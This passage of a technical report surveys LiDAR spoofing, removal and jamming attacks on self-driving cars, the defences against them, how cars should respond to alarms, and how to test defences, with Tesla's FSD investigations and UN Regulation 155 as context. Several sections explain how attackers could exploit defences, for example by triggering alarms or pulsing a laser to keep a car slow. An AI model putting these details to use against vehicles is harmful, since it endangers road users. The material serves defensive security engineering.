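An attacker doesn't need to remove every point to hide an object from a detector. In simulations with 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, erasing all the pedestrians completely required an attack covering 8 degrees, and erasing all the vehicles required 24. But PointPillars' average confidence dropped below its detection threshold at only 2 degrees for pedestrians and 6 for vehicles.

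The researchers also tested three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. Without an attack, these systems detected 63% to 80% of the pedestrians. When the attack covered 4 degrees, each detected only 4%, even though the pedestrians were still in the unaltered camera images. One of the systems, from Autoware, accepts an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half.

A different design could recover some of these pedestrians by relying on the camera in directions where the LiDAR sector is empty. It could keep the pedestrians that the camera detects and accept less accurate distances for them.

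Two existing defences failed against the removal attack. One was CARLO, and the other was a method from Hau's group for exposing attacks that hide objects. The researchers proposed two replacements, called fake shadow detection and azimuth-based detection (azimuth is the horizontal angle of a laser ray). They tested both on simulated and real attack data:

| Check | Attacks detected | Genuine data wrongly flagged |
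|---|---|---|
| Fake shadow detection | 91.2% | 17.5% |
| Azimuth-based detection | 100% | 0.02% |

If the error rates apply to each scan, at ten scans a second the first check would raise 6,300 false alarms an hour and the second about 7. The second is clearly the better starting point, although it doesn't recover the missing object either, and a carmaker would need to measure its false alarms on wet roads and in open country, where gaps are common.

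Jamming instead scatters random points over the attacked area. Sato's group suggests that software could look for this pattern, which rarely occurs in normal scans. Here too, the software could detect that the data was bad but could not determine what was in front of the car.

### Recovering the scene from the full waveform

The waveform method that Yoshida and colleagues published in April 2026 is the strongest evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that jamming is almost impossible to undo in software.

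The neural network PULSAR-Net labels each part of a waveform as background, genuine echo or attack. The software then deletes the parts labelled as attack and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

Because the attacker's pulses look the same in all the waveforms recorded at one moment, subtracting the average waveform removes some of the attack, but it leaves traces behind and also weakens genuine echoes. In simulated jamming of nuScenes scans with five simultaneous beams, only 3% of the points lay within half a metre of their true positions without a defence. Subtraction raised this to 38% and PULSAR-Net to 86%. With only one beam at a time, PULSAR-Net still placed 68% of the points correctly, so the shape of a single waveform is useful evidence too.

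Restoring most of the points did not fully restore detection. CenterPoint's mean average precision across object types fell from 72.7% without an attack to zero under jamming, and reconstruction brought it back to about 59%. PointPillars came closer to its normal score, reaching 64% to 66% after reconstruction compared with 69.9% without an attack.

In physical tests, the recovery rate was 92% across four static scenes and 73% across three drives at up to 30.5 km/h, with vehicles about 3 to 59 metres away. The tests used CenterPoint as the detector, and PULSAR-Net had trained only on simulated attacks.

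In the static scenes, CenterPoint's average precision after reconstruction was 69.4%, slightly higher than the 67.1% without an attack. The drives have no such baseline, because the group couldn't repeat the same drive without jamming, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. The group labelled only vehicles in these tests, so the results don't show how many pedestrians the method would recover.

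PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. That is fast enough for driving, but a car's computer may have much less computing power to spare. Yoshida's group suggests running the network only when a simpler check detects jamming.

The amount of data helps explain why most commercial LiDARs don't supply waveforms. At ten scans a second, the scan of 46 million values described earlier would produce about 3.7 gigabits a second, assuming one byte per value. A point cloud with one 16-byte point per direction needs about 0.07 gigabits a second. A gigabit cable could carry the point cloud but only about a quarter of the waveform data.

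A supplier could reduce the data rate to about 0.9 gigabits a second by sending waveforms only for the 90 degrees ahead of the car. That would barely fit on the same cable and would still require new firmware from the supplier. An operator negotiating a contract for new LiDARs could ask for this access, but the owner of a finished car has little leverage.

If an attacker's light is strong enough to drive the receiver to its maximum output, a genuine echo arriving at the same moment adds nothing to the recorded waveform. Two different scenes can then produce the same waveform, and no network could tell them apart.

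### Building the protection into the sensor

A LiDAR can prevent some of this damage by recognising its own light. Sato's group strongly recommends random timing for future sensors because it poses no risk to people's eyes, causes little delay and doesn't shorten the sensor's range.

More complex fingerprints are expensive. Eye-safety rules limit how much laser power a sensor may emit in a given time, so a fingerprint of several pulses has to divide that power among them. Sato's group estimates that

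range with N pulses = range with one pulse / √N

A LiDAR with a range of 120 metres would reach 85 metres with two pulses and 60 with four.

Nonaka and colleagues avoid adding more pulses by making two pulses harder to imitate. For each measurement, their LiDAR chip chooses both the gap between the pulses and their relative strength at random. It accepts a returning pair only if

difference between measured and sent gap ≤ time tolerance

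and

difference between measured and sent strength ratio ≤ ratio tolerance

The surface that reflects the light weakens both pulses equally, so their ratio stays the same. If the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3 and only 1% of each comes back, the ratio is still 5 to 3. Suppose an attacker's random pulses match the gap between pulses one time in ten, and the ratio also one time in ten. If the two matches are independent, the attacker gets both right one time in a hundred.

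In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, jamming destroyed every measurement when the fingerprint was off. When it was on, 73% of the points survived, and the pedestrian still appeared in the point cloud.

In this proof-of-principle test, the group scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the fingerprint to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet checked pulses as they arrive. The experiment took place indoors and used the original jamming attack, not the adaptive one that defeated timing fingerprints. An attacker who records the LiDAR's own pulses and sends them back could still pass the check, because those pulses have the right gap and ratio.

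The chip measures 1.5 by 0.65 millimetres and handles 16 receiver channels. The circuits that receive and digitise the light use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, or about 50 milliwatts in total. That is 60% less than the 7.8 milliwatts per channel of an earlier design, because the high-power part switches on only around a pulse. The group doesn't give separate figures for the security circuits, so it is unknown how much of the area and power they account for.

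The prototype's clearer drawback is its limited range. It reached 120 metres with a target that reflects 90% of the light, but only 50 metres with one that reflects 10%, which is closer to dark clothing. The group attributes this limit to a component in its optical setup, not to the fingerprint. Even so, 50 metres leaves little room to stop from motorway speed.

Because this protection requires a new sensor, a fleet operator would also have to pay for fitting it.

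### What each kind of data allows

In the table below, "recoverable" means software can give the planner a usable picture of the scene. "Detectable only" means it can detect a problem but can't determine what is there. "Neither" means the data contains no usable sign of the attack. The classification is a judgement based on the published tests. Every row except the last assumes the attacker hasn't altered the camera images.

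| Threat | One point cloud | Successive point clouds | Point cloud and camera image | Full LiDAR waveforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse phantom close to the car | Recoverable with a well-tuned check | Recoverable if it appears suddenly | Recoverable | Untested |
| Phantom with as many points as a real car | Neither | Detectable only, if it appears suddenly or jitters | Detectable only | Untested |
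| Phantom in line with a real vehicle | Neither in most cases | Detectable only, if it moves implausibly | Detectable only, if the software estimates distance from the image | Untested |
| Removal that leaves an empty sector | Detectable only | Detectable only | Partly recoverable, with a less accurate distance | Untested |
| Jamming | Detectable only | Detectable only | Partly recoverable, with a less accurate distance | Recoverable for most vehicles |
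| False data that matches a real scene in every available reading | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

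## What the car does after an alarm

The planner has to choose a speed and a path even when the software can't determine what is in front of the car. The right choice depends on the kind of alarm.

If a check correctly flags an object as a phantom, the road is clear and the car should not brake, but if the check is wrong, the object is real and the car must brake. The reverse is true of an alarm about missing data, where a correct alarm means that something may be hidden and a false one means that the car can carry on. The planner therefore needs to know what the check found, in which direction and at what distance, rather than only that an attack was detected.

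### Five responses

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the suspect object | The car may hit a real vehicle or person | The car ignores a phantom and drives on normally |
| Distrust one sensor | The car loses good data and may miss objects that only this sensor detects | The false data no longer affects the car, provided the other sensors cover the same area |
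| Slow down | The journey takes longer, and following drivers have to adjust | The car has more time to detect a hidden object and hits it less hard if it doesn't |
| Hand over to a driver | The driver takes over for nothing and may take the next alert less seriously | An attentive driver can avoid the hazard, but a distracted one may react too late |
| Stop | The car blocks the road, and another vehicle may hit it | The car doesn't run into a hidden object, but an attacker who wanted it to stop has succeeded |

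Discarding the object is a suitable response to an alarm about a phantom, and CARLO does this. If the software instead keeps the object and marks it as uncertain, the car can ease off the accelerator while it waits for another scan or sensor to confirm whether the object is real.

To stop relying on a sensor, the car needs another source of the same information. ISD-SLAM can stop using the LiDAR to estimate the car's position because wheel and inertial data can replace it for a short time. If the LiDAR is also the car's only good source of distances to other vehicles, the car has no substitute for those measurements and also has to slow down.

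Stopping on a motorway can be deadly. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla blacked out its account of the crashes in the public reports, so we don't know why the cars stopped, and nothing suggests an attack. A car that has to stop should first try to reach the hard shoulder, if the road allows it.

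### How sure the car has to be

A response makes sense when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. If p is the probability that the alarm points to a real danger, the car should respond when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × harm caused by responding needlessly

which is the same as

p > harm caused / (harm caused + harm avoided)

Suppose hitting a hidden pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm. A needless emergency stop counts as 10, because someone may run into the car, and needless gentle slowing counts as 0.1. Let p be the probability that the car will hit a hidden pedestrian if it does nothing. If an emergency stop always prevents the collision, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. If gentle slowing prevents half the harm, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.1 / 500.1, or about one in 5,000.

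The units are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic. Attacks are rarer than false alarms, so most alarms will justify only a mild response.

### How braking on every alarm helps an attacker

Many attackers want the car to stop. Without a defence, they have to create a phantom object that the detector accepts as real. If the car brakes on every alarm, a phantom that the defence catches will also stop it.

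If the car braked whenever CARLO rejected a box, both the accepted and the rejected phantoms would stop it, and the attack success rate in Sun's tests would rise from 5.5% to about 80%, the same as without CARLO. Braking on alarms from a defence that works on points could raise the rate further. ADoPT catches nearly all of the denser phantoms, including those the detector doesn't report, so an attacker using them would stop the car almost every time.

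The attack also becomes easier to carry out, because the attacker only needs to set off the alarm. Jamming or blinding a sensor takes much less skill than drawing a phantom, and a good detector would easily detect either one and raise the alarm.

Ignoring alarms isn't a solution, since an attacker who hides a pedestrian wants the car to keep going. A reasonable compromise is to limit how hard the car may brake because of an alarm alone. At a limit of 1 metre per second squared, a car doing 108 km/h would take ten seconds to slow to 72 km/h, which following drivers can cope with. The car would brake harder only if it had other evidence of an obstacle, such as a camera detection. An attacker could still slow the car but couldn't easily cause a pile-up.

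### What false objects do to the brakes

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested two simple controllers of the kind that acts just before the brakes. One was automatic emergency braking, which calculates

time to collision = distance to the obstacle / closing speed

and brakes hard if the result is below 1.2 seconds. The other was adaptive cruise control, set to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

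The group used six simulated traffic scenarios, including motorway driving, stop-and-go traffic and vehicles cutting in. It ran each one 120 times with normal perception, then repeated the scenarios with errors and again with safeguards. It put the errors directly into the list of detected objects instead of simulating the attacks that might cause them.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A phantom appears on the motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
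| The vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds on the motorway | Collisions in 27.3% of runs |
| The software overestimates distance by 20% | Braking starts 0.5 seconds late on average |
| An object flickers in and out of the data | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The collisions happened after the missing vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and assessed the danger from scratch, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. A tracker that keeps a record of a vanished vehicle for a second or two could avoid some of that delay.

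Three safeguards helped, and none needed access to the point cloud or the detector. The first allowed emergency braking only when an obstacle was present in three consecutive frames, which reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. The second limited how quickly the braking force could change, which stopped the repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5% of the affected runs. The third slowed the car whenever detections became unstable. It cut motorway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs but made journeys 6.8% longer.

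With all three switched on, collisions fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%.

The three-frame rule is the easiest of these for an attacker to get around. In 72.6% of the runs with false braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, or about three frames at ten frames a second. An attacker who knows the rule will try to make the phantom last longer. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles by 0.2 seconds, the time between the first frame and the third, and a car at 108 km/h travels 6 metres in that time.

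Slowing down worked better because it doesn't depend on deciding which objects are real. But an attacker can exploit the way the car returns to normal speed. If the car speeds up as soon as the alarm clears, switching a laser on and off can make it lurch just as a flickering object does. If the car waits for five seconds without an alarm, a brief pulse every four seconds keeps it slow indefinitely, though on most roads that is less of a problem than lurching.

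The study is a preprint, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Emergency braking requires a time to collision below 1.2 seconds, yet it occurred in 6.1% of normal runs, where the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds. The paper also reports that the hardest emergency braking in normal runs was 6.0 metres per second squared, but that 4.8% of normal cases exceeded 6.5. Some references don't support the claims they accompany. For example, the paper cites a review of LiDAR technology on how emergency braking works. The mechanisms are plausible, but a carmaker shouldn't rely on the percentages without repeating the tests.

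### Which errors lead to collisions

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), which revises a framework from October 2025, reports a much larger simulation. In it, a self-driving car approaches a junction without traffic lights from 250 metres away. Five cars with right of way cross in front of it at up to 54 km/h. The self-driving car's controller predicts the gaps between them and adjusts its speed to pass through the middle of one.

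The framework changes the information that passes from perception to the controller, so engineers can use it whatever sensors or detector a car has. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with the error module on. Collisions rose from a little over 1% of runs to about 4%. The odds of a collision, meaning the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none, changed as follows:

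| Error | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| The car misses one of the crossing vehicles | 5.2 times |
| The car has a blind sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| All positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| The car perceives a phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| The information is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 times |
| Distances to the junction are wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

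These ratios probably understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, each run had only a 1% to 50% chance of having an error added, so on average about four in five of those runs contained no error.

The group also found that the average minimum distance to the nearest crossing car fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when errors were added. Something other than the errors may account for much of this reduction, because the paper's statistics imply that it was almost the same whether the probability of an error was 1% or 50%. The odds of a collision, however, did depend strongly on that probability.

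The simulation used the same controller throughout, so it can't show which response to an alarm works best. It does give engineers a reason to worry more about missed vehicles than about phantoms, at least at junctions. But all the other traffic crossed from the side, so nobody could run into the back of the car when it braked for a phantom. Phantoms might turn out to be the more serious error in a motorway test.

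The result for old information also matters for defences, because a defence can itself delay data. MirrorGuard holds back suspicious points for longer than either delay in the simulation, but it delays only a small part of each scan, while the simulation delayed everything.

### How much to slow down

A car that can trust its data only up to a certain distance should be able to stop within that distance:

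trusted distance ≥ speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the limits are:

| Trusted distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h |

On a wet road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the limit for 40 metres drops to about 51 km/h. The formula assumes any obstacle is stationary and already in place. To stop for a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden sector 10 metres ahead, the car would have to be travelling much more slowly.

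The rule lets the planner limit the car's speed instead of stopping it or carrying on as before. If jamming affects the LiDAR but the camera can still detect vehicles reliably at 60 metres, the car can continue at up to 86 km/h. The rule works only if the software can estimate the trusted distance, and experience with Tesla's cars suggests this is difficult even without an attacker.

### Tesla's alarm for impaired cameras

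Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, relying on cameras alone and compensating in software. Teslarati reported at the time that cars without radar would have a lower maximum speed of 75 mph (about 120 km/h) for Autosteer, the lane-keeping function, and a longer minimum following distance. Tesla also sent new and existing cars a software update with a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

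The system is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026).

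NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes that the agency had identified, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

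The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it under NHTSA's crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that, if installed, the update might have affected, but not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

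Although these crashes involved poor visibility rather than attacks, they are the best evidence from real roads of how well software raises an alarm when the sensors cannot be changed. The alarm often came late or not at all, even though low sun is common and engineers can record as much of it as they like. An attacker who blinds a camera can choose the moment and the brightness, so there is little reason to expect the same software to do better against an attack.

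Late alerts are a particular problem when the car hands control to the driver. Suppose fog limits the view to 60 metres and the car is doing 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. If the software takes one second to recognise the fog and the driver takes two more to react, the car travels 75 metres before anyone brakes and another 52 metres before it stops. The car would have to start slowing down by itself while it alerts the driver.

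Drivers may also be unable to take over. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that drove through a motorway closure in California on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active, but the case illustrates that a handover does little good if nobody is watching the road.

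### What the regulator asked for in July

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 questions, several of which would help in judging this kind of alarm. The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also asked which conditions the software can't recognise.

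In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can more easily miss a real one. NHTSA also asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers.

The request that attracted the most attention was for the emails, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document. Tesla had already given the agency the document itself, which isn't public.

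In mid-October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as ongoing, and no recall or closure had become public. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but the agency can also close one without further action. Outsiders can check little because nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

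### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Tesla defends using only cameras by arguing that a second type of sensor can make perception worse. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that cameras are enough and that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more noise than useful information. Tesla also argues that conflicts between sensors are difficult to resolve.

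Whether a noisy sensor does harm depends on how the software uses it. Suppose the camera's estimate of a vehicle's sideways position is typically off by 0.3 metres at 50 metres, and the radar's by 1.7. If the errors are independent, a plain average has a typical error of

√(0.3² + 1.7²) / 2 ≈ 0.86 metres

which is almost three times worse than the camera alone. If the software instead weights each reading by 1 / error², the result is

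1 / √(1 / 0.3² + 1 / 1.7²) ≈ 0.295 metres

which is very slightly better than the camera alone. For distance and speed, radar is usually the better sensor and would get most of the weight. So radar needn't add noise to the final estimate, provided the software knows how good each sensor is.

Tesla has a point about that proviso. If the software matches a radar echo from a bridge to the lane below it, no choice of weights will help, and the car may brake unnecessarily. In fog, the software also has to detect that the camera has become less reliable and give it less weight, which the degradation detection system had trouble doing. But once the software detected the problem, a car with radar would at least have another sensor to rely on.

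Critics argue that Tesla knew this. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the company removed radar against its engineers' advice. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which retells Electrek's reporting, adds that Musk admitted in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but said no good enough radar existed. Electrek (2026) replies that such radar is now widely available. It also expects the "Radar Saves Us" document to show that radar detects what cameras miss, but concedes that it doesn't know what the document contains.

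The case for LiDAR rests partly on examples from Waymo, which uses it. A blog post, *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026), describes two videos that a Waymo executive showed in August 2025, in which pedestrians were about to step into the road and LiDAR detected them before the cameras did. The videos are weak evidence because Waymo chose its own best clips, and LiDAR also works less well in fog. Radar is the more obvious remedy for the conditions in these nine crashes.

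Even if the critics are right, Tesla would probably try to answer any recall of the 3.2 million cars already on the road with software first, because fitting a new sensor to each car would cost far more than the sensors themselves. That software could warn earlier, slow the car sooner or stay off in thick fog, but it couldn't make the cameras detect a vehicle that the fog completely hides.

### Braking for nothing

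A more sensitive alarm would have warned more of those drivers in time, but it would also have gone off more often on clear roads. NHTSA also investigated the opposite error, unexpected braking, in an inquiry that covered about 695,000 Teslas and closed in July 2026.

The inquiry's closure is weak evidence that needless braking is rare or harmless. A regulator may close an inquiry because the events have become less frequent, because they cause few crashes or because a software update has dealt with them. The number of cars doesn't give a rate of false braking, but rare errors add up quickly across so many cars. If 695,000 cars were each driven for an hour a day, one needless stop per 10,000 hours of driving would mean about 70 a day.

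In its July request for EA26002, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether the software missed more real hazards after each one. A maker that receives complaints about sudden braking has good reason to raise the threshold for an alarm, but a higher threshold makes the software more likely to miss a real hazard, such as a stationary car in low sun. If the car responds to a doubtful alarm by slowing gently instead of braking hard, each false alarm does less harm, so the maker can set a lower threshold.

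## Testing the defence and deciding whether it is good enough

To set an alarm threshold, a carmaker has to know how often the defence misses an attack and how often it raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic. Published results rarely give either rate for a particular car. Khan and colleagues list short-term evaluation and a lack of real-world testing among the main gaps in attack research. Results can also change a lot between tests. When another group rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and attacked it differently, the share of real objects it wrongly rejected was about ten times as large. A maker or operator therefore has to run its own tests, with its own sensors, detector and computer.

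### Six tests

| Test | Failure it exposes | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving data | The defence mistakes weather, clutter or unusual objects for attacks | Alarms on untouched scans, and more missed pedestrians and vehicles than without the defence |
| Known attacks | The defence doesn't work, or the team has built it wrongly | The attack success rate barely falls when the defence is on |
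| New positions and sensors | The settings suit only the data that the team tuned them on | Good results at one distance or on one LiDAR, poor results elsewhere |
| Adaptive attacker | The defence works only against attackers who don't know about it | The success rate climbs once the attacker knows the code and thresholds |
| Full driving loop | The car responds badly, even to correct alarms | Collisions, needless stops, lurching or late braking |
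| Target computer | Processing takes too long | Late or skipped scans, especially on busy streets |

Testing in this order saves work, because a defence that raises constant alarms on an empty road is hardly worth attacking. A quick timing trial at the start can also rule out a method as slow as ADoPT, but the final timing must be measured with the rest of the car's software running.

The ordinary data must come from drives that nobody used for tuning. Randomly splitting one drive's scans between tuning and testing doesn't achieve this, because scans a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. The drives should include fog, wet asphalt, glass buildings and low sun, which can leave the same traces as an attack. These drives matter most for alarms that learn what normal data looks like. Such alarms can catch new attacks, but Tsai and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour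 can cause many false alarms or misses.

A test with known attacks needs a result without the defence for comparison. If an attack fools the unprotected detector in 10 of 200 trials and the protected one in 8, the 4% success rate against the protected detector reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The team should also include attacks that the defence doesn't claim to stop. CARLO targets phantoms, but it made removal attacks slightly more effective, and a test with phantoms alone would not have shown this.

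For the third test, engineers should vary one condition at a time, such as distance, object type or sensor model, so they can trace a drop in performance to its cause. CARLO did well at 5 to 8 metres on one dataset but did little better than guessing at 30 metres or on a different LiDAR. A fleet with two LiDAR models and three mounting heights needs results for all six combinations.

The adaptive attacker should be a separate team with the source code, the thresholds and a fixed amount of time. Evaluators should score the defence against the team's best attack rather than its average one, because a real attacker would also use the best.

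The team also needs to check the test itself, which it can do in simulation by replacing every point in one sector with the points of a real car. A defence that uses only a single LiDAR scan should fail almost every time, because the data is the same as for a real car. If it still catches the phantom, it may be reacting to a trace of the editing that a real attack wouldn't leave, which would make the earlier results suspect too.

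Tests of the full driving loop start in a simulator and move to a closed track. Engineers run each scenario with the defence on and off, with and without an attack. Some runs should have another car following closely behind. In others, a real pedestrian should step out in a direction where the defence has just flagged a suspected phantom, to test whether the flag delays braking.

### How often the alarm is wrong

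A LiDAR running at 10 scans a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a defence wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the car gets 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds.

A common remedy is to act only when the defence flags three scans in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be

0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125

Over 36,000 scans, that comes to 0.0045 false alarms an hour, or about one every 222 hours.

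But errors in successive scans are not independent. If a wet patch of road confuses the defence, the patch will still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each falsely flagged scan has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 180 flagged scans an hour then form about 36 episodes, averaging five scans each. Of these episodes, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) last for at least three scans, so the car gets about 23 false alarms an hour. That is roughly 5,000 times as many as if errors were independent. Engineers should therefore count episodes in long recordings instead of multiplying error rates.

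Waiting also uses up distance. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 9 metres in the 0.3 seconds that three scans take, and the rule accounts for 6 of those metres.

If attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a car faces one attack per 100,000 hours of driving, and the defence catches 95% of attacks but raises one false alarm every 222 hours. In 100,000 hours it would raise, on average, about 450 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 475 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the defence could raise no more than about one false alarm per 105,000 hours.

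Attacks are far more common in a test set than in real driving, so testing hides this problem, as it did with CARLO.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what the car does in response. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, one false alarm per 222 hours of driving means about 45 a day across the fleet. That is tolerable if the cars only ease off the accelerator, but 45 emergency stops a day would soon cause a crash.

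### Meeting the deadline

CARLO takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds to check an object. If it checks 20 objects one after another, it needs

20 × 8.5 = 170 milliseconds

but the next scan arrives after 100. The software falls another 70 milliseconds behind with every scan, and after ten scans it is 0.7 seconds behind. It could skip scans to catch up, but the car would then react to older information or leave some objects unchecked.

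The check on one object doesn't depend on the others, so several processor cores can share the work. If the detector needs 40 of the 100 milliseconds, one core can check seven objects in the remaining 60. Three cores could check all 20 objects in 59.5 milliseconds, and four could do it in 42.5. The gain may be smaller if the cores compete for memory or the detector already uses them.

The computer can also check one scan while the detector works on the next. This helps the computer keep up with the sensor but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner.

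An average running time can hide the slowest cases. A single doubtful box can make CARLO miss the deadline, because its slow test alone takes about 100 milliseconds. MirrorGuard finished 98.9% of scans within 100 milliseconds on a server processor, but at ten scans a second, the other 1.1% would be nearly 400 late scans an hour.

An attacker may be able to cause such delays deliberately with input that makes the detector report many objects, or many doubtful ones, which take longer to process. The car may then brake late for a real hazard, even if the defence correctly rejects every false object. A sudden rise in processing time or in the number of reported objects can reveal the attack, though a crowded crossing can cause a similar rise.

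The software can check the nearest objects in the car's path first, stop at a fixed time and treat every unchecked object as real. This keeps the car from ignoring a pedestrian because the computer ran out of time, but it may also make the car treat some phantom objects as real. Engineers should test the defence with the largest number of objects the detector can output, while all the car's other software is running. They should also test it on a hot computer, since many chips slow down to avoid overheating.

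### What a test without failures proves

If a defence stops an attack in every trial, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Let p be the failure rate and N the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N, this gives

p ≈ 3 / N

which statisticians call the rule of three.

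| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Autoware made no false stops in its 20 simulated drives with MirrorGuard, so the true rate could be as high as 14%.

The rule also works for hours of driving. To show that a defence causes less than one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours, a carmaker needs to drive 30,000 hours without one. A hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 30 days. If one needless stop occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

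The trials have to be independent. Three hundred scans of the same phantom within 30 seconds are closer to one trial than to 300. Thirty drives on different roads give the team more information than one drive with 30 times as many scans.

The bound also covers only the kind of attack in the trials. If a defence stops all 3,000 phantoms placed 5 to 8 metres ahead on open road, the bound on the success rate for phantoms of that kind is 0.1%. A phantom behind a real vehicle might still succeed every time, and no number of open-road trials would reveal it. This limit matters more for attacks than for natural hazards such as fog, because an attacker can look for the cases a particular defence misses.

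### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is a cybersecurity regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. A manufacturer needs approval under it to sell a new type of vehicle in countries that apply it. Four of its requirements matter most for a software-only defence:

- Before approval, the manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, implement proportionate protection and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of that protection. The approval authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle, with a focus on the highest risks.
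- The manufacturer must include measures to detect and prevent attacks, and to supply data for investigating them afterwards.
- At least once a year, it must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that its protection still works.
- It must notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance. A new defence for an existing model may therefore lead to further tests.

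The regulation requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" besides its listed threats, so they must assess LiDAR and camera spoofing even though the list doesn't name either. The list does include interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The protections listed for these threats mostly concern remote or unauthorised access and wouldn't stop a laser or a roadside mirror. If a listed protection isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

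UNECE sets no maximum attack success rate or false alarm rate, and no minimum number of trials. The manufacturer has to convince the authority that its testing was sufficient.

The current text has applied since January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists amendments under discussion in 2026, mostly about vehicles built in several stages, separately approved components and risks from fleet operators. In May, Germany also asked what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer shuts down and can't meet its long-term duties. This matters for a software-only defence, which may need updates for 10 or 15 years.

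### Where the two ISO standards divide

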